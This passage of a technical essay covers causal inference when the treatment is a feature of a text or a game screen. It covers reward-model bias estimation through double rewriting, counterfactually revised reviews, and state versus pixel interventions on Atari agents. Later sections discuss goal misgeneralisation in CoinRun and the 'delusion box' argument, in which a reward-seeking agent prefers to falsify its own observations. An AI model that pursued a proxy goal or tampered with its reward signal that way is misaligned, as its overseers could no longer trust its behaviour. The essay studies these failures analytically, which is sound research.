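A surname appears in one place in an application, so a tester can replace it without changing any other word. But sentiment, politeness and humility are spread over a whole text. To make a rude letter polite, the tester has to rewrite most of it, and the polite version will probably also be longer, vaguer or better punctuated. Readers may also infer other differences that neither letter mentions.

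### Why random assignment is not enough

Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, study attributes that a researcher can change only by changing the text. They call such an attribute a latent treatment, but it is a feature of the text, not a latent factor in the world behind it. For example, they ask whether negative campaign advertisements discourage people from voting.

Let A be 1 if a text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. B stands for all the other features of the text that affect the response, and Y(a, b) is the response to a text with A = a and B = b. The average effect of the attribute is

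Σ_b (E[Y(1, b)] − E[Y(0, b)]) · P(B = b).

Researchers usually estimate this by taking the average response to texts with the attribute and subtracting the average response to texts without it. Fong and Grimmer prove that this works under four assumptions:

1. Each person's response depends only on the text that this person reads.
2. Which text people read is unrelated to how they would respond to it, and every text has some chance of being read.
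3. A and B together capture everything in the texts that affects the average response, and every value of B occurs both with and without the attribute.
4. A and B are independent of each other across the texts, or B has no effect on the response.

Assigning texts at random satisfies the second assumption but doesn't help with the fourth, which concerns how features occur together in the texts. Fong and Grimmer show this with invented numbers for advertisements that differ in only two ways.

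| Advertisement | Share of all advertisements | Turnout among people who see it |
|---|---|---|
| Not negative, no policy | 20% | 40% |
| Not negative, about policy | 40% | 50% |
| Negative, no policy | 30% | 35% |
| Negative, about policy | 10% | 39% |

Negativity lowers turnout by 5 percentage points in advertisements that don't discuss policy and by 11 points in those that do. Half of all advertisements discuss policy, so the average effect is −8 points. But comparing turnout among people who see a negative advertisement (36%) with turnout among the others (46.7%) gives an estimate of −10.7 points. The extra 2.7 points, which a larger sample would not remove, arise because negative advertisements here rarely discuss policy, and discussing policy raises turnout.

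The problem is common. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles from two political science journals, including 29 survey experiments. In 66% of the experiments, some other feature of the texts could have explained the result. 97% used only one text per condition, so the effect might not hold for other texts with the same attribute.

Fong and Grimmer's remedy is to write many versions. In one experiment, they assembled texts about the protests in Hong Kong from randomly chosen statements. They wrote 100 versions of one statement, which said that the United States had made a commitment to the territory. This statement raised support for helping the protesters by 5.2 points out of 100 in 2019 and by 2.7 points when they repeated the experiment in 2020. Texts with the statement also mentioned dates from decades ago more often, which might have had its own effect. Fong and Grimmer could adjust for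 the dates because they varied between texts, and the estimates fell only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5.

Adjustment works only for features that somebody thinks of, and some features should not be adjusted for. For example, Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for an advertisement's tone, because a negative tone is part of what makes an advertisement negative.

### Two arguments for gun control

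Deciding what belongs to an attribute is often hard. In *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) discuss arguments by two survey participants. One participant demands gun control "immediately", claims to know that guns are "weapons of murder", and denies that they protect people. The other calls gun control controversial, admits to being unsure what to do, and suggests that some basic legislation "could be a start".

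The cautious argument has more intellectual humility, which Tierney and colleagues define as respecting other people's beliefs, considering counterpoints, and admitting the limits of one's own beliefs. It also has no vivid language. A reader who finds the other argument more persuasive may be responding to its certainty or to the phrase "weapons of murder".

The right comparison depends on who is asking. A platform that recommends posts may want to know how people respond to humble posts, including whatever usually accompanies humility. An author deciding how to phrase a particular argument wants to know the effect of humility alone.

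To measure humility alone, Tierney and colleagues asked people to write arguments and collected 176 humble ones and 167 others. Other participants then reversed the humility of each argument and tried to keep everything else the same. 1,400 evaluators gave 6,994 ratings of 1,830 texts. The estimate is the average difference between each original and its own edited versions, so anything the editors preserved cancels out.

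The edited version of the first gun-control argument keeps the phrase "weapons of murder" and the denial that guns protect people. But the edit also changes the demand for gun control from "immediately" to "soon", weakens the claim about guns to say only that they "can be" weapons of murder, and lengthens the argument from 25 words to 38. "Can be" admits uncertainty, so it arguably belongs to humility. The change to "soon" weakens the demand, which the definition of humility doesn't cover. Tierney and colleagues therefore seem too generous in describing the edit as preserving everything except humility.

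Evaluators rated the humility of the edited texts from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded the 6% of edits that had changed humility in the wrong direction. This check can catch an edit that failed to change humility, but not one that also changed the urgency. In the experiment, humble wording made arguments seem less aggressive but also less informative and less persuasive. If many edits also made the demands less urgent, that may explain part of the loss of persuasiveness.

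### Rewriting twice

Language models can rewrite texts far more cheaply than people can, but they tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite. In *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed a way to correct for this. They use it to study reward models, which developers use to score answers to prompts when training language models. If a reward model scores longer answers higher, training will tend to produce longer answers, so developers want to know which attributes it rewards.

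In one test, the reward model gave a score of −7.6 to a film review that began with "It" and had typos in many of its words. The language model GPT-4o rewrote the review so that it no longer began with a vowel, and also corrected the typos without being asked. The reward model scored the rewrite −5.6. Comparing the two reviews suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

GPT-4o then rewrote the corrected review so that it began with "It" again. The typos did not return, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, as one would expect, since starting with a vowel should not change the score.

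To write this as a formula, let R(y) be the reward for a text y, and let Re(y, w) be the result of rewriting y so that its attribute has the value w. For a text that has the attribute, the estimate is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

For a text without it, the estimate is

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Both formulas subtract the reward without the attribute from the reward with it, and both use only rewritten texts. The average of δ over all texts estimates the overall effect. Reber and colleagues also average over each group separately, because making a helpful answer unhelpful may change the reward by more than making an unhelpful answer helpful.

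To see why the error can cancel, suppose a text consists of the attribute w, other features z that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and features ξ that it may change, such as typos. The proof makes two assumptions:

- Rewriting replaces ξ with a random draw from one fixed distribution, whichever way the attribute changes.
- The reward is a sum of two parts, R = R₁(w, z) + R₂(ξ), so ξ has the same effect on the reward whatever the attribute is.

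Let ξ′ be the result of the first rewrite and ξ″ the result of the second. For a text with the attribute,

δ = R₁(1, z) − R₁(0, z) + R₂(ξ″) − R₂(ξ′).

Since ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, the difference between R₂(ξ′) and R₂(ξ″) averages zero, which leaves the effect of the attribute. Comparing the original with a single rewrite adds an error, R₂(ξ) − R₂(ξ′), which is the difference between the original writer's habits and the language model's. This error has the opposite sign for texts without the attribute, so it cancels in the overall average if both groups are the same size and equally untidy, but not if typos are more common in one.

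Reber and colleagues tested this by adding more and more typos to reviews that began with a vowel and none to the others. The apparent effect of the vowel became increasingly negative when they compared only the originals or compared originals with single rewrites, but it stayed close to zero when they used two rewrites. In another test, they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should be about zero, while strengthening the correlation between length and positive sentiment in the data. The estimate from comparing only the originals changed greatly and the single-rewrite estimate drifted, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

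For several leading reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the simple comparison did, and larger effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of data in which longer answers also differ in other ways. One of the models was designed to correct such biases in another. According to RATE, it improved less on length than the simple comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity. Nobody knows the true effects for these models, so these findings depend on RATE's assumptions.

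### When the errors don't cancel

Suppose a reward model gives a review 4 points, adds 1 if the review is positive, and subtracts 2 if it is full of typos. The effect of positive sentiment is then 1 point. We start with a positive review full of typos, which gets 3 points, and try three rewriters.

| What the rewriter does to the rest of the text | Original | Made negative | Made positive again | Original minus first rewrite | Second rewrite minus first |
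|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects all typos | 3 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Corrects all typos, and adds a detailed complaint to negative versions only | 3 | 4.6 | 5 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| Corrects half of the remaining typos each time | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

With the first rewriter, a single rewrite gets even the sign wrong, and the double rewrite recovers the true effect.

The second rewriter's complaint adds useful detail, which raises the score by 0.6 points. The complaint disappears whenever the review becomes positive, so its effect on the score never cancels out. Further rewriting doesn't help, because the scores alternate between 4.6 and 5.

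The third rewriter breaks the assumption in another way, because its result depends on how many typos are left. If we start from a negative review with the same number of typos, the scores are 2, 4 and 3.5, so RATE gives 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. In a collection with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the average is 1 again. Gradual tidying therefore distorts the effect for each group, but the distortions can cancel in the overall effect.

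Reber and colleagues propose checking for leftover errors by varying which features occur together in the data and seeing whether the estimate changes. If only the positive reviews have typos, the third rewriter gives an overall effect of 1.25 instead of 1, so the check would detect its error. The check would not detect the second rewriter's error, because that rewriter gives 0.4 whether or not the original review has typos.

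Both kinds of change occur in Reber and colleagues' examples. One original answer was a request to clarify what "task rabbit" meant. When GPT-4o made the answer more positive, it also replaced the request with an explanation of the service, and the reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The second rewrite was less cheerful but kept the explanation, and its reward was 0.094. RATE compares the two rewrites, so it attributes only 0.014 to sentiment, whereas comparing the first rewrite with the original would attribute 0.031.

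Another answer introduced a list of what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do. The negative version listed what the degree is "unable to" do, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the original meaning, and the reward rose to 0.109. RATE attributes the whole difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites to sentiment, although the negative version also contradicts the original and is probably false.

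RATE's additivity assumption can also fail. If positive sentiment adds 1 point to a tidy review but only 0.2 to an untidy one, RATE still estimates an effect of 1 point for an untidy original, because it compares only tidied versions. That estimate is correct for reviews in GPT-4o's style but not for the reviews people wrote.

Some texts barely have the attribute being changed. After two rewrites to change its sentiment, a neutral question about folding clothes became a question about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read the rewrites to find such cases, and they avoid datasets in which the attribute is not well defined.

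### Adjusting for the differences afterwards

A researcher can describe each text with a list of numbers and use statistics to compare texts that are otherwise similar, instead of removing unwanted differences from the texts. This is difficult because the attribute is part of the text. If the numbers capture everything about a text, they also capture whether it is humble, so no two texts have the same numbers but differ in humility.

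Tierney and colleagues found this problem in tests based on their own arguments. When they made a text's respectfulness a strong confounder, the adjustment methods based on language models failed, while a method based on simple word counts came close to the correct effects. (Their definition of humility includes respect for other people's beliefs, however, so it is debatable whether respectfulness should count as a confounder at all.)

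Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use the internal state of the language model that generates the text. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model writes new texts or repeats existing ones word for word. The researchers record its internal representation of each text, for example the 4,096 numbers that one version of Llama 3 computes at the last word or part of a word.
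2. People read the texts and rate them.
3. A neural network learns a shorter summary of the representation that, together with the attribute, predicts the ratings.
4. The researchers estimate how probable the attribute is for each summary, and use this to compare texts with and without it.

Some earlier methods trained the summary to predict both the attribute and the ratings. Imai and Nakamura leave the attribute out of that training, because if the summary predicted it perfectly, there would be no texts with the same summary but different attributes to compare.

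The method requires a condition called separability, which means that the attribute is not a function of the other features that affect the ratings, and those features are not a function of the attribute. In simulations with invented ratings of politicians' biographies, the method worked well when the attribute was a military background. When the attribute and the confounder were two topics that shared most of their typical words, every method failed, including this one. With this method, the failure was at least detectable, because the estimated probabilities of the attribute were very close to zero for many texts.

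They also applied it to real ratings from an earlier experiment, in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100. It estimated that a military background raised the rating by 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two earlier methods gave −4.3 and +45.7 on the same data. An increase of 46 points is hard to believe, so the result favours the new method, but the correct value is unknown.

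For this analysis, Llama 3 only repeated biographies from Wikipedia, so its internal representation doesn't describe what led people to write them. The representation can still be used to measure the effect on readers, who respond only to the words, but it wouldn't help anyone find out what a biography would have said if the politician had never served.

### Steering the writer

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, change the text as the language model generates it. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the model's internal activity into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Some of these numbers correspond to recognisable concepts. Raising one of those and converting the list back into internal activity tends to make the text express more of that concept.

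Feldman and colleagues did this at 25 strengths for each of 300 texts from each of three collections, producing 607,500 texts. Some concepts grew steadily stronger as the strength setting increased. Others did not respond, or did not change for a long stretch and then jumped. A separate language model rated whether the texts were still coherent. To estimate an effect, the researchers compared the 20% of texts with the most of a concept to the 20% with the least.

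They expect steering to change other features, so they adjust for a numerical description of each text. To keep the description from revealing the concept, they first subtract from each number the value predicted from the concept alone. They prove that the remaining error is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the other features still differ between the two groups after the adjustment, and L measures how strongly readers respond to such differences.

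This bound is useful only if δ is small, and the subtraction can keep δ large. Suppose steering makes texts 40 words longer on average, and each extra word raises a reader's rating by 0.01 (invented numbers). After the subtraction, the description records only whether a text is long or short for its own group. Two texts with the same description can therefore differ by 40 words, which makes the estimate wrong by 0.4. Imai and Nakamura's method does not subtract this difference, so its summary can keep the actual length, provided some texts in both groups have similar lengths.

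In simulations with a true effect of 5, the subtraction greatly reduced the error. But Feldman and colleagues calculated the simulated responses from the descriptions after the subtraction, so a difference in length between the groups could hardly affect these responses. The simulations therefore don't show how well the method corrects for such a difference.

### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

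People can make much smaller changes than language models usually do. Kaushik and colleagues gave each of 2,500 film reviews to two crowd workers, who revised it to reverse its sentiment while keeping it coherent. Each revision took about five minutes, and workers were paid 65 cents for it. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one per review, which left 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews.

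Many of the changes were tiny. One worker changed the description of a world from "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Others added sarcastic quotation marks or changed 3 stars to 8.

The revised reviews also help to train classifiers. Suppose 70% of the negative reviews in a collection are about horror films, but only 30% of the positive ones are. A classifier trained on them may learn to treat horror as a sign of a negative review. Reversing a verdict doesn't change the genre, so 70% of the revised positive reviews are about horror, and 30% of the revised negative ones are. In the combined collection, the share is 50% for both verdicts, and the genre no longer helps to predict the verdict.

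The results for one small neural network fit this explanation.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

A network trained only on revised reviews does badly on the originals, as one would expect if it has learned the reversed associations.

Kaushik, Setlur, Hovy and Lipton gave a more general account in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), using simple linear models with random noise. For example, a classifier might receive two readings of a verdict, one from the words that express it and one from the genre. If the readings have independent noise, the best weight for each is inversely proportional to the variance of its noise. When both variances are 1, each reading gets half the total weight. If the variance of the genre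 reading rises to 4, its share falls to 20%. Revised reviews make the genre less informative in a similar way. By the same reasoning, adding noise to the words that express the verdict would make a classifier rely more on the genre.

This method can also teach a classifier to ignore useful evidence. Suppose 70% of the positive reviews praise the acting and 30% of the negative ones do. If workers reverse the verdict by changing what a review says about the plot, the remarks about the acting stay the same. In the combined collection, half of the reviews with each verdict praise the acting, so a classifier will learn to ignore this praise, as it does the genre. Joshi and He made this argument in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), and concluded that too little variety in the edits limits how well a classifier trained on such data handles new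 kinds of text.

Incomplete edits seem to be common, judging by the film reviews. When two workers revised the same review, both changed on average only 25.5% of the places that at least one of them changed. The figure was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest. Some of this difference is surely a matter of taste, but both workers had to reverse the verdict, so there must often have been several ways to do it. One worker made a positive review negative by adding that there was no "reason to continue watching past 10 minutes", but left the remark that the ending "is still shocking", which had originally been praise.

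A test with such pairs therefore measures the effect of changing just enough words to reverse a verdict. If a model's score hardly changes, the model may be ignoring sentiment, or it may be responding to praise the worker left in place.

### Running the same writer again

A language model's output depends only on its input, its parameters and the random numbers the software uses to choose each word. If a tester keeps the random numbers and changes the prompt or the model, the new text is what the model would have written under that change. This is an interventional counterfactual, with a known rendering process g and the same background conditions u. Nobody can rerun a human author this way, with one thing changed and everything else the same.

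One way to choose words is the Gumbel-max method. The model gives each possible next word w a score s_w, the software adds a random number G_w from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and the word with the highest total wins:

next word = the w with the largest s_w + G_w.

This method chooses each token (a word or part of a word) with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. To regenerate the text after an intervention, the tester calculates the new scores and adds the same random numbers as before.

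Different sampling methods can give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, so it matters which one the software used. Suppose a model continues "The film was" with "great", "long" or "dull", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the original text said "long", the probability that the new text says "dull" depends on the sampling method.

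| How the software chooses the word | Probability of "dull" after "long" |
|---|---|
| New random numbers | 0.40 |
| Gumbel-max with the same random numbers | 0.17 |
| One random number between 0 and 1, kept the same, with the words in the order above | 0.67 |

In the last row, "long" originally covers the range from 0.5 to 0.8. After the intervention, "dull" covers everything from 0.6 upwards, which includes two thirds of that range. The three methods would produce the same collection of texts over many runs of the model, just as different causal models of ageing can produce the same collection of photographs. But with the language model, the tester can look up which method the software used.

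The original random numbers are usually no longer available, but the tester can draw new ones that would have produced the observed text and regenerate the text with those. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues developed this approach in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024). They used it to study common ways of altering a language model, including changes meant to affect only one concept, and found that these had considerable unwanted side effects on the texts.

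Reusing the original random numbers makes side effects much easier to see. Without an intervention, the regenerated text is identical to the original, so the intervention caused every difference between the two texts. With new random numbers, much of the text would usually change even without an intervention.

A count of changed words should still be interpreted with some care. Once one word differs, the model chooses all later words in a new context. An extra word also shifts the rest of the text by one place, so each random number helps choose a different part of the sentence. A small change near the beginning can therefore lead to a completely different ending, while the same change near the end may affect only a few words.

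Suppose a tester has a model write a letter of complaint, then adds "be polite" to the prompt and runs the model again with the same random numbers. The new letter is polite, and it is also twice as long and no longer asks for a refund. It is exactly what the model would have written the first time if the prompt had included "be polite". But if a reward model scores the new letter higher, the politeness, the length and the missing request are all possible reasons, as they would be if a person had rewritten the letter.

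## Agents: changing the game state or the screen

A tester who edits a prompt changes one input and reads one reply, whereas each action by an agent playing a video game affects the next frame it receives. Unlike photographs and letters, game frames are rendered by a program, so a tester can change the game's state, such as the position of an enemy, and let the program draw the result.

### From the game state to the action

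In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) draw a causal diagram of how the game state leads to an agent's behaviour. The game state determines the pixels through a rendering function, F. The network turns the pixels into logits, or scores for the available actions, which the agent uses to choose one. Its choices over many frames make up its behaviour.

They used the diagram to examine saliency maps, which colour the parts of a frame by how strongly they affect the network's output. To make one, a researcher might blur a small patch, or paint over an object with the background colour, and measure how much the logits change. In the diagram, these edits act on the pixels, downstream of F.

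Editing pixels can produce a frame that is inconsistent with the game's rendering process, F. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and F never draws a blurred ball in any state of the game. The network never received such a frame in training, so its output may mean little. Blurring the ball on the screen also leaves its position in the game state unchanged. If a tester moves the ball in the game state instead, F draws an ordinary frame with the ball in its new position.

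Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims were backed by more direct experimental evidence. Researchers still use such maps. For example, *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies them to five agents that play the platform game CoinRun.

### Three classes of intervention

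Atrey and colleagues classify interventions by what they change. Here, "concepts" are the descriptions a person would use, such as "a tunnel through the bricks".

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concepts of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise that people can't see but that alters the network's output |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the scene |
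| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Change | Teleporting the player |

"Fat-hand" is an older term for an intervention that unintentionally alters something besides its target. For example, teleporting the player also changes the distance to every enemy. How an intervention is classified depends on the concepts the tester has in mind. Mirroring a Breakout screen, for instance, preserves "there is a tunnel" but not "the tunnel is on the right".

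The table has no row for an edit that changes the pixels and the concepts but not the state. Painting a coin onto a frame is one such edit, since a viewer sees a coin that the game doesn't contain. Painting over an enemy is another, since the enemy is still in the game. Atrey and colleagues suggest that object-based saliency methods might count as semantics-preserving or fat-hand, but by their own table they can't, because they leave the state unchanged.

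### Moving the bricks

Atrey and colleagues ran their experiments on *Toybox*, a set of Atari games that Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rewrote for such experiments. A tester can pause a game, export its state, change that state and resume play.

They first tested a popular claim that Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks so the ball bounces around behind them. The saliency map was bright around a tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, the brightness weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

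This undermines the map as evidence for tunnelling, but it doesn't show how the agent plays. Tosch and colleagues tested that directly with another trained agent. For each brick, they removed all the others in its column, so that one hit would complete a tunnel, and timed how long the agent took to hit it. The median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The agent cleared one central column very quickly and a few nearby bricks fairly quickly, but took about equally long over the rest. It sent the ball to the same places whatever the layout, which is hard to reconcile with aiming at tunnels.

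### Changing the score

Amidar resembles Pac-Man, with a player who has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the score on the screen was often as salient as the player. The game is deterministic, so an agent could use the score as a guide to how far along a memorised route it is. They tested this with four changes:

- resetting the score to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
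- setting it to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step

They averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps. All four changes affected the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to the original pattern. For the object-based maps, the change in reward correlated only weakly with the change in saliency (0.041 to 0.274), so someone looking only at the maps would have missed most of the difference in play.

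The text describes these correlations as statistically insignificant for all but one of the changes, but in the appendix only the fixed score, at 0.041, is insignificant. The p-values mean little because they are consistent with a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent, when in fact the total reward carries over from one step to the next. The researchers also kept an agent's last reward after it died and set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps, so an early death could create some correlation by itself. The main conclusion still holds, because even the largest correlation accounts for only 7.5% of the variance.

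It is less clear whether the test changed the score or only its display. Atrey and colleagues call their target the "displayed score", but they changed it in the game state, and F then drew the new digits. The agent had finished learning and saw only pixels, so the score could affect the agent only through those digits, unless it also changed something else in the game, such as extra lives. If it didn't, painting the same digits onto every frame would have led to the same play. The result is evidence that the agent responds to the digits, but not that it treats them as a count of points.

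Changing the state produces a screen that F can draw, but the test also shows that the new state may be impossible to reach by playing, such as a score of 3,000 on the first step. If an agent plays badly when the score counts down, it may have been relying on the score to find its route, or it may respond badly to unfamiliar digits.

### Moving the enemies

In the last case study, Atrey and colleagues tested an impression they had formed from watching the saliency maps, that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. They first recorded the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames, and concluded that the two were not correlated. But the correlation was statistically significant for two of the enemies. One became more salient at close range (r = −0.275) and the other became slightly less salient (r = 0.119). The table also gives −0.298 for a third enemy, but this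 is probably a misprint for −0.03, which would fit its p-value of 0.35.

When the researchers then moved salient enemies nearer to the player or further away, none of the five slopes of saliency against distance differed significantly from zero. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the estimates were imprecise. For the enemy with the correlation of −0.275, saliency changed by −0.008 per unit of distance in ordinary play and by −0.011 when the researchers moved it. The p-value of 0.75 for the second slope implies a standard error of about 0.034, which is too large to detect an effect as small as the one in ordinary play. The data do rule out a strong and consistent relationship of the kind that observers thought they saw.

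### What time adds

Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that a tester could have moved the Breakout bricks by editing pixels. The bricks are flat coloured rectangles that cast no shadows, so shifting their pixels can produce exactly the frame that F would have drawn.

Let s be the game state and s′ the state the tester wants to imitate. As with photographs, an edit e can replace the real change if it produces exactly the frame rendered from s′, so that e(F(s)) = F(s′). If the agent chooses each action from the current frame alone, the edit and the state change are equivalent for this one frame.

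The agent then takes action a, and the rules of the game, T, turn the current state, the action and any chance events u into the next state. After the state change, the next frame is F(T(s′, a, u)). After the screen edit, it is F(T(s, a, u)), because the state is still s. The two frames usually differ, even though the agent took the same action.

A variant of Pong shows how this happens. In the original game, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that use this paddle to estimate the ball's height. Saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so they don't reveal this shortcut. To expose it, the researchers overwrite the game's memory so that the computer's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. The agents then play worse.

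A tester could instead paint a motionless paddle over the moving one. While the ball travels towards the agent, the computer's paddle can't affect it, so the frames are the same as in the altered game. When the agent hits the ball back, the opponent in the altered game starts from where it stopped. The opponent behind the painted frames has followed the ball all along, so it may return a shot that the motionless opponent would have missed.

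Even a real state change may not last. Tosch and colleagues concluded that the enemies in the original Amidar probably follow a fixed list of positions. If a tester moves such an enemy next to the player, it jumps back to its listed position at the next step. This doesn't matter for a saliency map of one frame, but it invalidates a test of whether the agent runs away from the enemy.

Tosch and colleagues therefore changed T as well as the state. They gave the enemies new rules of movement, such as turning at random or chasing a player they could see, and placed them close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well because it used a button for jumping over enemies. When they disabled the button, the agent died quickly under every rule except the fixed list it had trained on. It seems to have learned the enemies' paths more than how to avoid enemies.

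Blüml and colleagues made many such changes. To check that the altered games were not simply harder, they compared agents on 15 games with people who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes. People scored higher on 13 of the altered games, slightly lower on one and clearly lower on Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the best of the standard deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance on ten of the 15 altered games. This is good evidence that the agents rely on details that people can do without. It doesn't always identify which detail, because one change can affect several. Stopping all the cars in a road-crossing game, for instance, changes their positions, their movement and the gaps between them at once.

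### A coin moved and a coin painted

In the 2021 CoinRun experiments of Langosco and colleagues, touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The researchers moved the coin from its usual place at the end of the level in the game itself, so the agent could collect it in its new place.

Suppose a tester leaves the real coin at the end of the level, erases it from every frame, and paints a coin in the middle. The first frame can be identical to one from a game where the coin really is in the middle, but the two episodes have very different outcomes.

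| Agent | Coin moved to the middle | Coin painted in the middle, real coin hidden at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for anything that looks like a coin | Reward of 10 | No reward for reaching the painted coin |
| Always goes right | Reward only if it runs into the coin on the way | Reward of 10 at the end |

A tester who judged the agents by their reward would draw the wrong conclusion from the painted coin, because the agent that ignores coins does better. The painted coin also leads to a frame that never occurs in training, because the agent can stand on the coin and keep playing, whereas a real coin would end the game. To avoid this, the tester would have to run a second copy of the game with the coin in the middle, show the agent its frames, and stop when that copy ends. But the agent would then be playing the second copy, which makes the edit a state change.

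Even with a real coin, reward is an imperfect measure of what the agent pursues, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by calculating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin that is in the game state but not on the screen. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had a small effect on its route. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The gap may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it did not seek out the coin and ran straight past it.

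Langosco and colleagues used both single frames and episodes to find out what had replaced the coin as the goal. Their system had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. Single frames are enough for this test because the critic had no memory of earlier frames.

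To test the actor, they made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stayed there or come back. A tester relying on the critic's response to single frames would therefore have got the agent's goal wrong.

Training the agent on levels with the coin in other places can also prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in only 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them throughout the level.

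If such levels are too rare, training may hardly penalise the wrong goal. Suppose an agent scores 10 points less than it could have in one level out of 1,000. This lowers its average by only 0.01 points, but its largest shortfall is still 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes training an agent to minimise its largest expected shortfall instead of maximising its average reward. The paper proves that this protects against the wrong goal even when maximising the average does not.

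*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a similar test of an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner of a grid and the lava never moved. The tree suggested that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. This confirms the reading of the tree, but it is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than the CoinRun result. Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" only for agents that continue to act competently, and an agent that gets stuck may have no other goal.

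### A goal about coins or a goal about pictures of coins

After training with coins in random places, an agent heads for the coin. Its goal may be about the coin itself or about the sight of one on the screen. The CoinRun experiments can't distinguish between these, because every coin the agent could see was actually in the game.

There is a simple argument that no test with a single frame could tell us either:

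1. An agent without memory chooses its action from the current frame alone.
2. A perfectly painted coin gives the same frame as a real one.
3. The agent therefore responds to both in the same way, whatever its goal.

Langosco and colleagues' agent had no memory and received one frame at a time, so the argument applies to it exactly. The network's internal activity is also identical for the two frames, so examining it doesn't help. An imperfect painting doesn't help either, because an agent that ignores a painted coin of a slightly different yellow may just have a goal about a particular shade.

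But the argument covers only comparisons between a real coin and its picture. A single frame can also offer a choice between them, if it shows both a real coin and a switch that makes pictures of coins appear. An agent without memory could have learned to press the switch or to leave it alone, so its action might reveal its goal. Still, we can't tell from the frame what the agent expects the switch to do, and it might press the switch because switches opened doors in training.

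Ring and Orseau analysed a similar choice with their "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their argument about an agent whose goal is a reward signal between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and r its average reward without the box. Using the box is worth at least p, since a working box always shows the maximum reward. Not using it is worth at most r·p + (1 − p). Using the box is therefore better whenever

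p > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the agent should use the box once p exceeds two thirds, and exploration can bring p arbitrarily close to 1. Hibbard notes that the original arguments are not complete proofs.

His own proposal is an agent that infers a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations, and judges what the model implies about the world. If z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, the value of h is

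u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs when they are out of sight in the kitchen. The value has to depend on actions as well as observations. Two histories may contain the same pictures of coins, but if the agent pressed the switch in one of them, then according to its model, the coins in that history are not real. He supports the proposal with two examples, not a general proof.

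A sequence of choices can use this difference to test an agent that has a memory:

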